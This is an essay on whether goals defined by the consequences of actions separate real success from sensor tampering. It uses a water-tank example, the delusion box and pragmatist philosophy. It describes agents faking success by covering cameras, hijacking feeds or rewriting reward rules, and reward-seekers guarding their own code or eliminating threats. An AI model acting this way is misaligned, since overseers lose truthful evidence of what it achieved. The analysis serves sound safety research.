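# Whether Values Defined by the Results of Actions Separate Real Outcomes from Sensor Tampering

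## Reaching a goal and faking the evidence for it

Sensor tampering means changing how an artificial agent's observations depend on the world so that they wrongly indicate success. A car seller who winds back an odometer tampers with a sensor to fool someone else. An agent that chooses its actions based on its own sensor readings can have a reason to fool itself in the same way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

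Several proposals try to define an agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by faking the evidence. One of them defines value by what would happen if the agent acted, so encouraging sensor readings have no value by themselves. Competing definitions base value on the observations alone, on the agent's own model of the world, or on facts that perhaps no test could reveal. Comparing them requires a little formalism, which nearly all of them share.

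### The agent and its score

At each time step, the agent sends an *action* to its environment and gets an *observation* back. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The *state* is how the world actually is. The agent has no direct access to the state, and two different states can produce the same camera image. A *policy* is a rule that takes any history and returns the next action.

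A *utility function* is the score that the agent tries to make high. In the version that Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out, it assigns every possible history $h$ a number $u(h)$ between 0 and 1. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it spreads its belief over many candidates and drops those that conflict with its history. That gives it a probability $\rho(o \mid ha)$ of observing $o$ if it takes action $a$ after history $h$. Two equations then fix what it does:

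$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao) \qquad\quad v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_{a} v(ha)$$

The left-hand equation gives the value of an action by averaging over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The right-hand equation gives the value of a history as its utility, multiplied by a weight $w$ for how far in the future it lies, plus the value of the best action from there. The agent takes whichever action has the highest value.

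These equations don't specify what $u$ should depend on, and most of the disagreement is about that. In *reinforcement learning*, the observation includes a number, the reward, and utility is that number. Other utility functions depend on only the observations, or on both observations and actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the mathematics for a wide class of functions over histories without requiring a reward signal.

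The set-up idealises the agent by placing it outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. A real agent is made of the same material as its surroundings, and events there can damage or rewrite it. The idealisation causes limited problems for studying sensor tampering, because the camera can still be in the environment, where the agent can tamper with it, while the agent's reasoning stays outside.

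### Two places to tamper

Designers can express their wishes as a reward function, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as a program that takes in observations, computes a number and stores it in memory for the training procedure to use. An agent might rewrite this program or corrupt the observations it receives.

Everitt and colleagues base their analysis on a distinction between two kinds of tampering. *Reward-function tampering* changes the rule that scores outcomes, while *input tampering*, another name for sensor tampering, changes the information that the rule receives. They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there.

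In one version of the grid, two special tiles hold the numbers that set the value of a rock and a diamond, and stepping on a tile flips its number between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both numbers to +1, then delivers both rocks and diamonds. It sees the grid correctly but has corrupted the reward rule. In the other version, the agent sees only four squares, and stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view of one of them. The agent earns most by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. The reward rule is unchanged, but it now counts diamonds that don't exist.

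Preventing an agent from tampering with its reward function may not prevent it from tampering with its observations, and vice versa. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should evaluate possible futures with its current reward function, so that it has no incentive to adopt a laxer one. But if the current function counts diamonds in the camera image, the agent can still earn reward by taping pictures of diamonds to the lens. Conversely, a reward function that takes past actions into account can give no reward to an agent that taped pictures to its lens. But as Everitt and colleagues note, it cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it. The common term *wireheading* is used for both kinds of tampering. It comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. Everitt and colleagues classify the rats' behaviour as reward-function tampering,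 while Hibbard uses the term for the *delusion box*, Ring and Orseau's device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as disrupting the link between an agent's observations and the features of the world that matter to the task, beyond that link's normal variation. An agent that turns its head changes what it sees without tampering. An agent that tapes a picture over its camera lens has tampered if this breaks the link between diamonds and images of diamonds, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The definition depends on what the designers intended, and I doubt it could avoid this, since physics alone does not determine which arrangement of camera and picture is wrong.

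Tampering of this kind can also work by hiding bad news. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) gives two examples, a falsified report and a hidden observation. Trained agents have already done something close to this. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes, including one about game-playing AI that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success.

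### A tank and a camera

The proposals are easier to compare in a smaller example, where an agent must fill an empty water tank. The agent can observe the tank only through a camera that reports "full" or "empty" after every action. The agent has seven actions to choose from.

| Action | Effect on the tank | Effect on the camera |
|---|---|---|
| FILL | Full with probability 0.9; otherwise no change | None |
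| DRAIN | Empty | None |
| LOOK | None | None; the agent gets a fresh report |
| COVER | None | A picture of a full tank, taped over the lens |
| WIPE | None | Removes a taped picture, but not a glued one |
| GLUE | None | The same picture, fixed permanently |
| SIMULATE | None | A program takes over the feed and answers every later action as a full tank would |

With a picture over the lens, FILL and DRAIN still move real water, but the camera keeps reporting "full". The reports from the program behind SIMULATE don't depend on the water either, but they change with the agent's actions. If the agent drains the tank, the program reports "empty". If the agent then fills it, the program reports "full" nine times in ten, just as a real tank would be full nine times in ten.

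SIMULATE is thus a case of *indistinguishable tampering*, meaning that any later actions yield the same observations as they would after real success. None of the seven actions is reward-function tampering, which would require an eighth action that rewrote the scoring rule so that "empty" earned full marks.

An agent that knows all these rules could start with FILL, COVER, GLUE or SIMULATE. Any of these can produce the report "full", and all but FILL are certain to.

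### Three meanings of "grounded in action"

Someone who wants the agent to care about water might say its values should be grounded in action rather than appearances. That could describe three different designs.

On one reading, the value depends on what the agent would observe if it took various actions from the present state. Vanessa Kosoy develops this idea in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, starting from the fact that people pursue things they do not perceive. For example, Alice gives money to an anti-malaria charity and may never see the result, although someone could go and check. Kosoy attaches value to what she calls an instrumental state, or *predictive state*, which is everything about a situation that affects what the agent would observe under some course of action. It consists of the probability of each observation after each action, together with the new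 predictive state that would follow, and so on without end. The agent need not take any of these actions. A tank has its value because of what WIPE or DRAIN *would* lead to, even if nobody wipes or drains anything. A value that depends only on the predictive state is an *action-grounded value*, and it is the same for any two situations with the same predictive state, however they came about.

The phrase can also mean that the value depends on what the agent did. The utility function then takes the actions in a history as input, as well as the observations, and can give no credit to any history that contains COVER. Daniel Dewey's *observation-utility agent* is of this kind, despite its name, because it uses its current utility function to score possible future histories, actions included. This gives the designer a great deal of freedom, perhaps too much. For one version of the diamond grid,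 Everitt and colleagues write down a reward that the agent gets only if it steps up once, steps right and stops. That does prevent tampering, but anyone who can write such a rule could have programmed the three moves directly. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* generalises this worry. If rewards may depend on the remembered history as well as the predictive state, every policy is optimal under some reward, and a goal that can fit any behaviour does little to explain what the agent is aiming at.

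The value may instead depend on what the agent's model predicts its actions will do to the world. Such an agent first infers a model from its actions and observations, then scores what the model represents. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him even when they are out of sight. Because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness by a mental model built from observations, which covers more than he can see at the moment. Everitt and colleagues describe a close relative of this design, in which the score depends on the *belief state*, the agent's internal summary of its history. They add that the summary cannot hold more information than the history itself. A model therefore adds no evidence to what is already in the agent's memory, though it may put that evidence in a form that a designer can use more easily.

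The readings differ in whether they distinguish an agent that has just filled the tank from one that has just run the program with SIMULATE. The two situations are alike looking forward, since no later report will differ, but not looking back, because one history contains FILL and the other contains SIMULATE. A model that represents the tank separately from the camera feed also distinguishes them, as long as the agent's belief state preserves the fact that it ran the program.

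### Telling the difference and caring about it

An agent can tell tampering from success if something in its memory, or something it could later observe, would differ between the two. Whether it prefers success depends on how it scores them, and many agents could tell them apart without preferring success.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center, shows how this can happen. Someone trains a model to predict what cameras will show, then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well contain the information that they do, because it needs that information to predict the footage correctly. But the search ranks plans only by the footage, so the information about tampering doesn't affect which plan is chosen. Similarly, an agent that values reports of "full" can know exactly what COVER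 does and choose it for that reason. Ring and Orseau write in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* that when an agent takes this kind of shortcut, "from the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job".

Access to the true state would not be enough to stop an agent from valuing faked evidence. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a utility function that takes the full state as input, including any delusion, and returns the reward after the delusion has altered it. The input contains everything needed to recognise a faked reward, but the function still scores the fake highly.

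Demski and Garrabrant compare two agents that may understand a reward-issuing box equally well but have different goals. The first wants high output from the box, so it has a motive to break into it. The second uses the box as it stands to score the expected outcomes of its plans, and the plan to break in gets a low score. The second design protects against tampering with the scoring rule, but it protects the tank only if the score depends on something other than the camera's reports, because otherwise COVER will score well.

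Conversely, an agent might care only about real water but wake up, with no memory, in front of a camera on which somebody has already run SIMULATE. It would prefer a full tank to an empty one but have no way to tell which it had.

Each position on what the agent should value answers these two questions differently:

- With an *observation-only value*, which depends on what the agent observes and on nothing else, a full tank and a picture of one are worth the same whenever the reports are the same, whatever the agent knows about the picture.
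- An observation-utility agent can mark down a history because it contains COVER, GLUE or SIMULATE, provided that its utility function treats those actions as faults.
- An action-grounded value can rank a full tank above any fake that some course of action would expose, and has to rank it level with a fake that none would.
- If the agent's own model supplies the value, the agent can prefer real water as far as its model represents the water correctly and its utility function picks out the right part of the model.
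- A *hidden-state value* depends on the actual state of the world, whether or not any observation could reveal it, so it can rank a full tank above SIMULATE even for an agent that could never learn which of the two it has.

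## Values defined over observations

An agent that scores only its observations never has to guess how well it is doing, because observations are all it receives from the world. A program can turn them into a number without any theory of what causes them. But a designer who wants an agent to value a full tank has to find a way to specify what a tank is.

How much this matters depends on what the designers know, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases. In chess, the designers know the whole environment and can write the goal in terms of it. In the physical world, they know something about the environment, so they can describe the objects they care about and hope the description matches part of the model the agent learns. If they know nothing about it, Hibbard accepts that they cannot define a utility function over a model of the environment, though a reward signal would still work.

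Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, the best-known reward maximiser, fits this last case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI treats every computable way a world could behave and give out rewards as a hypothesis, and plans using a weighted mixture of them all. No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture cannot be computed. The score is easy to compute, because the agent only adds up the rewards.

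Rewards are also easy to provide, because people can simply give more reward when they like the results. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with a utility function over states of the world, which somebody has to write by hand. That is hard for a goal like making humans happy. The function typically also has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world, which its designers may not be able to read if the agent is a neural network.

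Richard Sutton's more general *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter note that formal results on when preferences take this form typically assume that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. They can't assume this for agents that work from histories. Even if some sum of rewards captures what the designers want, the agent maximises the rewards it receives, which may differ from those the designers meant to send.

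### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalize this gap. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation $o^e$, and a delusion box between the inner environment and the agent. The box applies a function $d: O \to O$ from observations to observations, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. Each action has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. In the tank example, COVER amounts to a box with a single program, which turns both "full" and "empty" into "full".

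The agent does not know at first that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a high probability to the existence of a box. They compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on future steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
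| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Halves with every step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly; otherwise 0 | Equal, up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, which is higher when the history was less probable in advance | All on one step, a fixed distance ahead | Not consistently |

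### How sure a reward-seeker has to be

Let $P$ be the agent's probability that a box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, it receives 1 per step whenever the box exists. Even if it receives nothing otherwise, the value of trying is at least

$$v_{\text{use}} \ge P \cdot 1$$

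If the agent leaves the box alone, it receives $r$ where there is a box and at most 1 where there isn't:

$$v_{\text{leave}} \le P r + (1-P) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(1-r)$$

Using the box is therefore better once $P > 1 - P(1-r)$. Moving the terms in $P$ to one side gives $P(2-r) > 1$, or

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once $P$ exceeds $1/1.5$, or about 0.67. One that averages 0.9 will use it once $P$ exceeds $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. The threshold is below 1 whenever $r$ is below 1, so enough evidence of a box will lead the agent to use it.

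The agent may well start trying to use the box at a lower probability than this. The calculation assumes that in every world without a box, leaving the box alone earns a perfect reward and trying to use it earns nothing. If trying doesn't reduce the reward in those worlds, any probability above zero that the box exists is enough to make trying the better choice.

The gain from tampering can also be very small. Suppose an agent gets 1 for each report of "full" and knows all the rules of the tank. It could repeat FILL until the camera reports "full" and then leave the tank alone. On average this produces $0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \dots$, or about 0.11, reports of "empty", while COVER produces none. Over 100 steps, the agent gets about 99.89 by filling the tank and 100 by using COVER. Its utility function gives the water itself no value that could outweigh this difference, so the agent tapes up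 the picture.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

A goal-seeking agent uses the box to save time. Suppose the shortest series of observations that satisfies its goal has length $k$, and reaching the goal honestly takes $l$ steps. Because utility halves with every step, faking the series is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-k}$ and honest work is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore fakes the series if $P > 2^{k-l}$. For example, if one observation is enough and the honest route takes four steps, the agent uses the box when $P$ is above one in eight. If the honest route is just as short as the faked series, this argument doesn't show that the agent would use the box.

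A prediction-seeking agent has a reason to use a delusion box because a program it writes for the box is easier to predict than the world. The number of errors a predictor makes before it learns how its environment works is roughly $-\log \rho(q)$, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of that environment. Many possible environments contain a delusion box, so together they have a higher prior probability than the actual one. The agent therefore makes fewer errors before becoming confident that there is a box than it would before learning everything about its surroundings. It can then program the box to show a predictable sequence and stop making errors. The agent gains from this only if the world is complicated enough to keep surprising it. In front of an untouched tank, LOOK always brings the same report, so the agent could predict perfectly without any tampering.

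Both agents blind themselves to the world because they have to replace their observations of it. The reward-seeking agent only has to replace its reward, so it can keep observing and planning. Ring and Orseau examine what it would plan for by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's original program is a "simpleton" that always receives zero reward. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its original code, since it can get full reward for as long as that code is intact. A goal-seeking agent might likewise try to make itself safe before it turns on the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

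The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. Its utility rises as its history rules out more of the environments it once thought possible. Output from its own program cannot help it tell apart environments that contain a box, since they would all return the same output. To learn more, it has to let observations from the inner environment through. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it plans, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude only that the agent will not use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

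Strictly speaking, this agent's value depends on its actions as well as its observations, because whether an environment is consistent with a history depends on which observations it would return for the actions the agent took. The agent learns nothing from a strange report if its own program made that report inevitable. But taking actions into account is not enough to prevent tampering, because the prediction-seeking agent also bases its predictions on its past actions and still uses the box.

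Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It resists the box, but it places no value on the tank being full. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also notes that noise distracts agents that seek unpredictable observations from working out which environment they are in. Such an agent could drain and refill the tank forever, because nobody can predict which attempts to fill it will fail. A later design avoids this by valuing *information gain*, which *AIXIjs* (2017) defines as the difference in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation. Once that agent knew how often FILL fails, it would gain nothing from watching it fail again, though it still wouldn't value a full tank.

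Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" to distinguish them from more rigorous theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. I find the argument about the reward-seeking agent persuasive, since it needs only a few lines of arithmetic and the assumption that the agent has learned about the box. The claims about prediction and knowledge are less secure because they rely on approximate error counts and on the expectation that a learning agent will end up acting like a fully informed one.

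### Judging the future by today's utility function

Protecting an agent's utility function does not stop the agent from tampering with its observations. Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for an agent that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau point out that this agent would still use the delusion box, which changes the agent's observations and leaves its code alone.

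The observation-utility agent has a similar strength and can have the same weakness. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from the complaint that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. Dewey's alternative takes the action with the highest expected score, where $h'$ is a possible future history and $u$ is the agent's present utility function:

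$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha)\, u(h')$$

A reward-seeking agent would use the total reward received during $h'$ instead of $u(h')$, so it has a reason to take over whatever issues the rewards.

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent will rate this change as perfect if it judges its future by the new function, but poorly if it uses the old one, because it would stop winning at chess. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove more generally, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function. Later work on reward functions calls this approach current-RF optimization.

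In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski calls the incentive to hack the source of rewards the "easy problem of wireheading". It is easy in that a change of design removes it. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a reward-seeking agent works against each safeguard people try, whereas an observation-utility agent does not have this problem.

The "hard problem of wireheading" arises when the designers cannot write down the utility function and must refer to something else, such as what humans want. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want only more of it. An agent that tries to satisfy human preferences could have a reason to hand out the drug, because the new preferences are easier to satisfy. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by imagining a magic button that rewrites human brains and asking whether the agent would expect to gain by pressing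 it.

The tank example has no human preferences to manipulate, but it still has a camera. The table below shows the expected score for the next step, starting from an empty tank. It adds REWRITE, an action that makes "empty" earn the maximum score.

| Agent | FILL | COVER | REWRITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking agent | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Observation-utility agent whose function reads only the reports | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
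| Observation-utility agent whose function gives 0 to any history containing COVER | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the current function correctly rejects REWRITE because the camera would still report "empty", but it accepts COVER because the camera would report "full". Demski makes the same point about an agent trained to recognise bridge-building, which may play itself a video of a bridge being built.

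### Learning the utility function

Dewey also allows for agents that are unsure what their utility function should be. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. If the drone judged the plan of finding out by its current, undecided utility function, it would see no benefit in knowing. It has to consider which utility function it would find most credible after learning where the person is. Dewey's *value learner* therefore replaces $u(h')$ with an average over candidate functions, weighted by how credible each would be after that history:

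$$\sum_{u} P(u \mid h')\, u(h')$$

This average is a function of the history, so a value-learning agent still fits the original framework. Whether such an agent tampers depends partly on what it accepts as evidence about its utility function.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes a learner that treats each reward it receives as the true utility of the current state. After receiving a reward of 1 in some state, it keeps only the candidate utility functions that give that state a utility of 1. Its expected utility for the state is then also 1, even if it got the reward by tampering with the sensor. The same holds for any other reward, so the learner ranks its actions exactly as a reward-seeking agent would.

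The paper's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may choose. For each state an action might lead to, the agent compares the rewards it expects to receive with the rewards its candidate functions imply. In a state where it has tampered with the sensor, it is almost certain to expect full reward, but its candidate functions may still assign the state different values. The agent may not choose an action that leads to such a mismatch. This check makes the agent consider more than the rewards themselves, because the candidate functions apply to states of the world.

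### Actions are part of the history

Despite their name, Dewey's agents need not have observation-only values. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that Dewey's interaction histories include the agent's actions. The agent in the third row of the table can therefore reject COVER, and a similar rule would let it reject SIMULATE.

It is hard to know which actions to reject. In the tank example, the tampering action is labelled COVER. A robot acts through the motors in its arm, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* notes that it is typically very hard to predict which sequences of limb movements would corrupt its sensors. A crude rule can also reject too much. If the agent covers the lens, wipes it clean and then fills the tank, a function that gives 0 to every history containing COVER still gives 0, even though the tank is full.

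The history also leaves out anyone else's actions, so if a visitor tapes the picture to the lens, the history contains no COVER. The utility function could still detect the fake by checking how the reports respond to the agent's actions. A camera that reports "full" immediately after DRAIN cannot be showing the tank, but the agent would have to drain the tank to run this test.

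## The pragmatist view that meaning lies in what action would bring about

Draining a tank to find out whether it was full wastes the water. An action-grounded value avoids this waste because it depends on what draining the tank *would* show. Long before artificial agents existed, pragmatist philosophers proposed a similar idea as a theory of meaning, in which "the tank is full" is a statement about what would follow from acting on the tank. If they are right, a designer could give an agent a goal about the water by describing those consequences.

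### Peirce's maxim

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished three grades of clearness. A person may recognise a thing on meeting it, define it in abstract terms, or know what difference it makes in practice. Peirce's rule for reaching the third grade, now known as the *pragmatic maxim*, is to consider which effects of an object might conceivably have practical bearings. He held that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object".

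Peirce based this view on the nature of belief. A belief is a habit of acting, so two beliefs that would lead to the same actions in all possible circumstances are the same belief in different words. Perception prompts each action, and the purpose of each action is to produce a result that somebody could perceive. Any real difference in meaning must therefore be a possible difference in practice.

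Peirce's most provocative example was communion wine, which Catholics hold is literally blood although it looks and tastes like wine. Peirce answered that people can only mean by "wine" something that has certain effects, "direct or indirect", on their senses. He called it "senseless jargon" to say that something has all the perceptible qualities of wine but is really blood. In his less contentious examples, a thing is hard if many other substances will not scratch it, and heavy if it falls when no force opposes it. These examples involve different kinds of effects, since wine affects a drinker's senses, whereas a hard object resists other objects.

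In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) restated the doctrine and renamed it "pragmaticism" to distinguish it from the versions of William James and others. The rational meaning of a word now lay in its conceivable bearing on how people conduct their lives. Peirce argued that only what could result from an experiment can bear directly on conduct, so a list of all the experimental results that a statement implies would define it completely. In an experiment, a person acts on chosen objects and then perceives how the world reacts. The meaning lies in the general fact that anyone who acts in a certain way under certain conditions will get a certain kind of result, rather than in any single experiment.

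Schmidt (2020), in *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism*, collects 61 of Peirce's formulations of the maxim and finds two ideas in them. Most readers take the maxim to turn a statement into predictions. "The tap works" would mean that if someone turned the tap, water would flow. Schmidt thinks Peirce eventually meant the maxim to give a rule to the person who believes the statement, such as "if you want water, turn the tap". The rule is a good one only if the prediction is true, and Schmidt calls the usual reading incomplete rather than incorrect.

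The difference matters for an agent's values because a rule of this kind takes the desire as given. If the agent wants the camera to report "full", its true belief about what COVER does gives it the rule "tape up the picture". Another formulation from 1905 makes this dependence on desire explicit by identifying the meaning of a symbol with the conduct that accepting it would lead to under all possible circumstances *and desires*. An agent might learn from the maxim what a full tank is, but the maxim cannot make the agent want one. A designer has to attach value to the predictions.

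### The diamond that nobody scratched

Peirce himself pointed out an awkward consequence of the 1878 version. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there, never pressed or scratched, until it burns up. Peirce wrote that there is "absolutely no difference between a hard thing and a soft thing" until someone tests them, and that calling this diamond soft would be inconvenient but not false. He thought that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose was a question about how to arrange the facts, not a question of fact.

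Defining a goal this way would be disastrous, because an agent could succeed by making sure that nobody ran a test. If nobody ever wipes the lens or drains the tank, then on this view an empty tank behind a picture is as full as a tank of water. Peirce did qualify the view slightly. He wrote that it probably makes no difference whether people call a stone in the darkness of the ocean floor brilliant, but that somebody may fish it up tomorrow. That qualification helps only with things that somebody eventually tests.

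Peirce later gave up this view. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains, he replaced conditionals about what *will* happen with conditionals about what *would* happen. "If we rub this diamond with most materials, it will not be scratched" describes nothing if the diamond burns first, whereas "If we were to rub it, it would not be scratched" holds whether or not anybody rubs it. The change reflected a new view of the metaphysics of possibility. The younger Peirce thought that calling something possible meant only that nobody knew it to be false, but by the late 1890s he held that possibilities are as real as actual events. According to *What Pragmatism Is*, a true general conditional about the future describes something real that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

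*Issues of Pragmaticism*, a companion paper of 1905, gives Peirce's reason for calling the untested diamond hard. The diamond is a crystal of carbon like other diamonds, and its hardness is connected to its other properties, whether it is inside a cushion or not. Anyone who called this diamond soft would have to deny laws that experiments on other diamonds support.

The same reasoning applies to an empty tank behind a picture. Wiping the lens would reveal that the tank is empty, and this is a fact about the present situation even if the agent never wipes it. The agent's probabilities $\rho(o \mid ha)$ also cover actions it rejects, but they express what the agent believes would happen, while Peirce's conditionals are about what really would happen.

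### What "the tank is full" would mean

On the revised view, "the tank is full" means that looking at the tank, wiping the lens, draining the tank, weighing it and so on would each have certain results. The table compares a full tank seen through a clear lens with three fakes, for an agent that has a scale as well as a camera.

| Test | Full tank | Empty tank after COVER | Empty tank after GLUE | Empty tank after SIMULATE |
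|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | "Full" | "Full" | "Full" | "Full" |
| Wipe the lens, then look | "Full" | "Empty" | "Full" | "Full" |
| Drain the tank, then look | "Empty" | "Full" | "Full" | "Empty" |
| Weigh the tank | Heavy | Light | Light | Light, unless the program also controls the scale |

If the agent values the whole column and not just the first row, it gains nothing from COVER, because wiping and weighing would reveal that the tank is empty. The list of actions could be extended indefinitely. A full tank would also put out a fire or water a garden, and a fake would have to pass each of these tests too. In 1905 Peirce wanted the meaning of a statement to serve "every purpose".

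Wanting to pass tests is a different goal from wanting the outcome they are meant to check. An agent that gets credit only for the tests it runs will look for tests that are easy to pass, or tamper with them, for example by altering a scale before weighing a tank on it.

### Lewis, Chisholm and abnormal conditions

Clarence Irving Lewis developed the most detailed version of this idea, most fully in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). He held that a statement about an object amounts to an endless set of conditionals of the form "if I did A, I would experience E", and that the statement and the set entail each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* gives the example of a person who sees a table and expects to feel something hard on reaching out a hand. Someone who thought they were hallucinating would expect something else. Lewis concluded that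 only a being that acts can have knowledge.

In *The Problem of Empiricism* (1948), his former student Roderick Chisholm attacked the step from the object to the experience. He relied on the rule that if a statement $P$ entails $R$, then $P$ combined with any further statement $Q$ still entails $R$. One of Lewis's examples was a doorknob. If it is really there, and I seem to see it and seem to reach for it, then in all probability I will seem to touch it. Now suppose I am also paralysed, have delusions of moving my hands, and never feel anything when I seem to grasp something. The doorknob could still be there, but it no longer follows that I will seem to touch it, so the doorknob's presence alone never entailed that experience.

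Another counterexample of this kind is a full tank viewed through a lens covered by a picture of an empty one, where looking produces the report "empty". Sensor tampering causes the opposite mistake, so that looking at an empty tank produces "full". In both cases the report depends on the conditions of observation as well as on the water, and those conditions can change while the water stays the same. Chisholm needed only the possibility of abnormal conditions to refute an equivalence, but a tampering agent also has a reason to create them.

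The obvious repair is to add a proviso that looking would produce "full" *if nothing covered the lens*. But lenses and pictures are objects too, so on Lewis's theory "nothing covers the lens" must itself become a set of conditionals about experience. These conditionals need provisos about the conditions for inspecting the lens, and each proviso mentions further objects. Nobody has found a way to complete the translation so that it mentions only actions and experiences.

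Lewis replied immediately after Chisholm's article in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*, in *Professor Chisholm and empiricism* (1948). He had claimed only that the experience would follow *in all probability*, and probabilities do not obey Chisholm's rule. The probability of feeling a doorknob can be high given that it is there and I reach for it, and low once the delusions are added:

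$$\Pr(E \mid P, A)\ \text{is high,} \qquad \Pr(E \mid P, A, Q)\ \text{is low.}$$

These two claims are consistent. Lewis also thought the alternative was scepticism, because experience could not confirm a statement about an object if the statement implied nothing about experience.

This is a good answer for an observer who does not choose the conditions. Suppose an inspector visits 1,000 tanks, half of them full, and somebody has taped pictures of full tanks over 10 of the lenses, chosen at random. The inspector can expect about 505 reports of "full", of which 500 are correct, so a report is about 99 per cent reliable. That figure no longer applies if an agent picks its actions to get the report, since the agent selects COVER for producing "full" without any water.

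W. V. Quine, another of Lewis's students, argued more generally in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that a hypothesis implies something about experience only in combination with background assumptions, including assumptions about the circumstances of perception. Suppose the agent tries to drain the tank and the camera still reports "full". The valve may have stuck, someone may have refilled the tank, or there may be a picture over the lens. The report shows that at least one of the agent's beliefs is wrong, but not which one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine concluded that people can hold on to any statement if they adjust enough of their other beliefs.

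If Quine is right, "the tank is full" has no list of experiences of its own. That defeats Lewis's translation, but not every attempt to base values on the results of actions. In Kosoy's formal version, an agent scores the whole pattern of what would follow from everything it might do, without dividing the pattern into the meanings of separate sentences. The designer still has to decide which patterns deserve a high score, and for that they need to know which patterns indicate water in the tank. This knowledge comes from a theory about tanks and cameras.

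### What a desire is for

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about what makes a desire a desire for one thing and not another. Bertrand Russell's answer in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) was also based on the results of action. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, and then it becomes quiet. Russell took the object of a desire to be whatever ends the restless behaviour. On this view, animals can have desires without picturing their goals. It also explains how people can be wrong about what they want, since only experience shows what will calm them.

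Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to Russell's theory in notes from 1929 and 1930, later published as *Philosophical Remarks*. He wrote that if I wanted an apple and someone punched me in the stomach, taking away my appetite, then on this theory the punch was what I wanted all along. In his view, Russell's mistake was to add a feeling of satisfaction to the wish and the thing that fulfils it, and to define fulfilment by that feeling. No such feeling is needed, because a wish for an apple already determines that an apple would fulfil it. The feeling can also occur without the apple, much as the report "full" can occur without the water.

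Russell's text contains a partial defence, since he allowed for accidents that interrupt a course of behaviour before it reaches its purpose, and a punch looks like such an interruption. But eating an apple and receiving a punch both stop the search for apples. Classifying one as the purpose and the other as an interruption seems to require already knowing what the person wanted.

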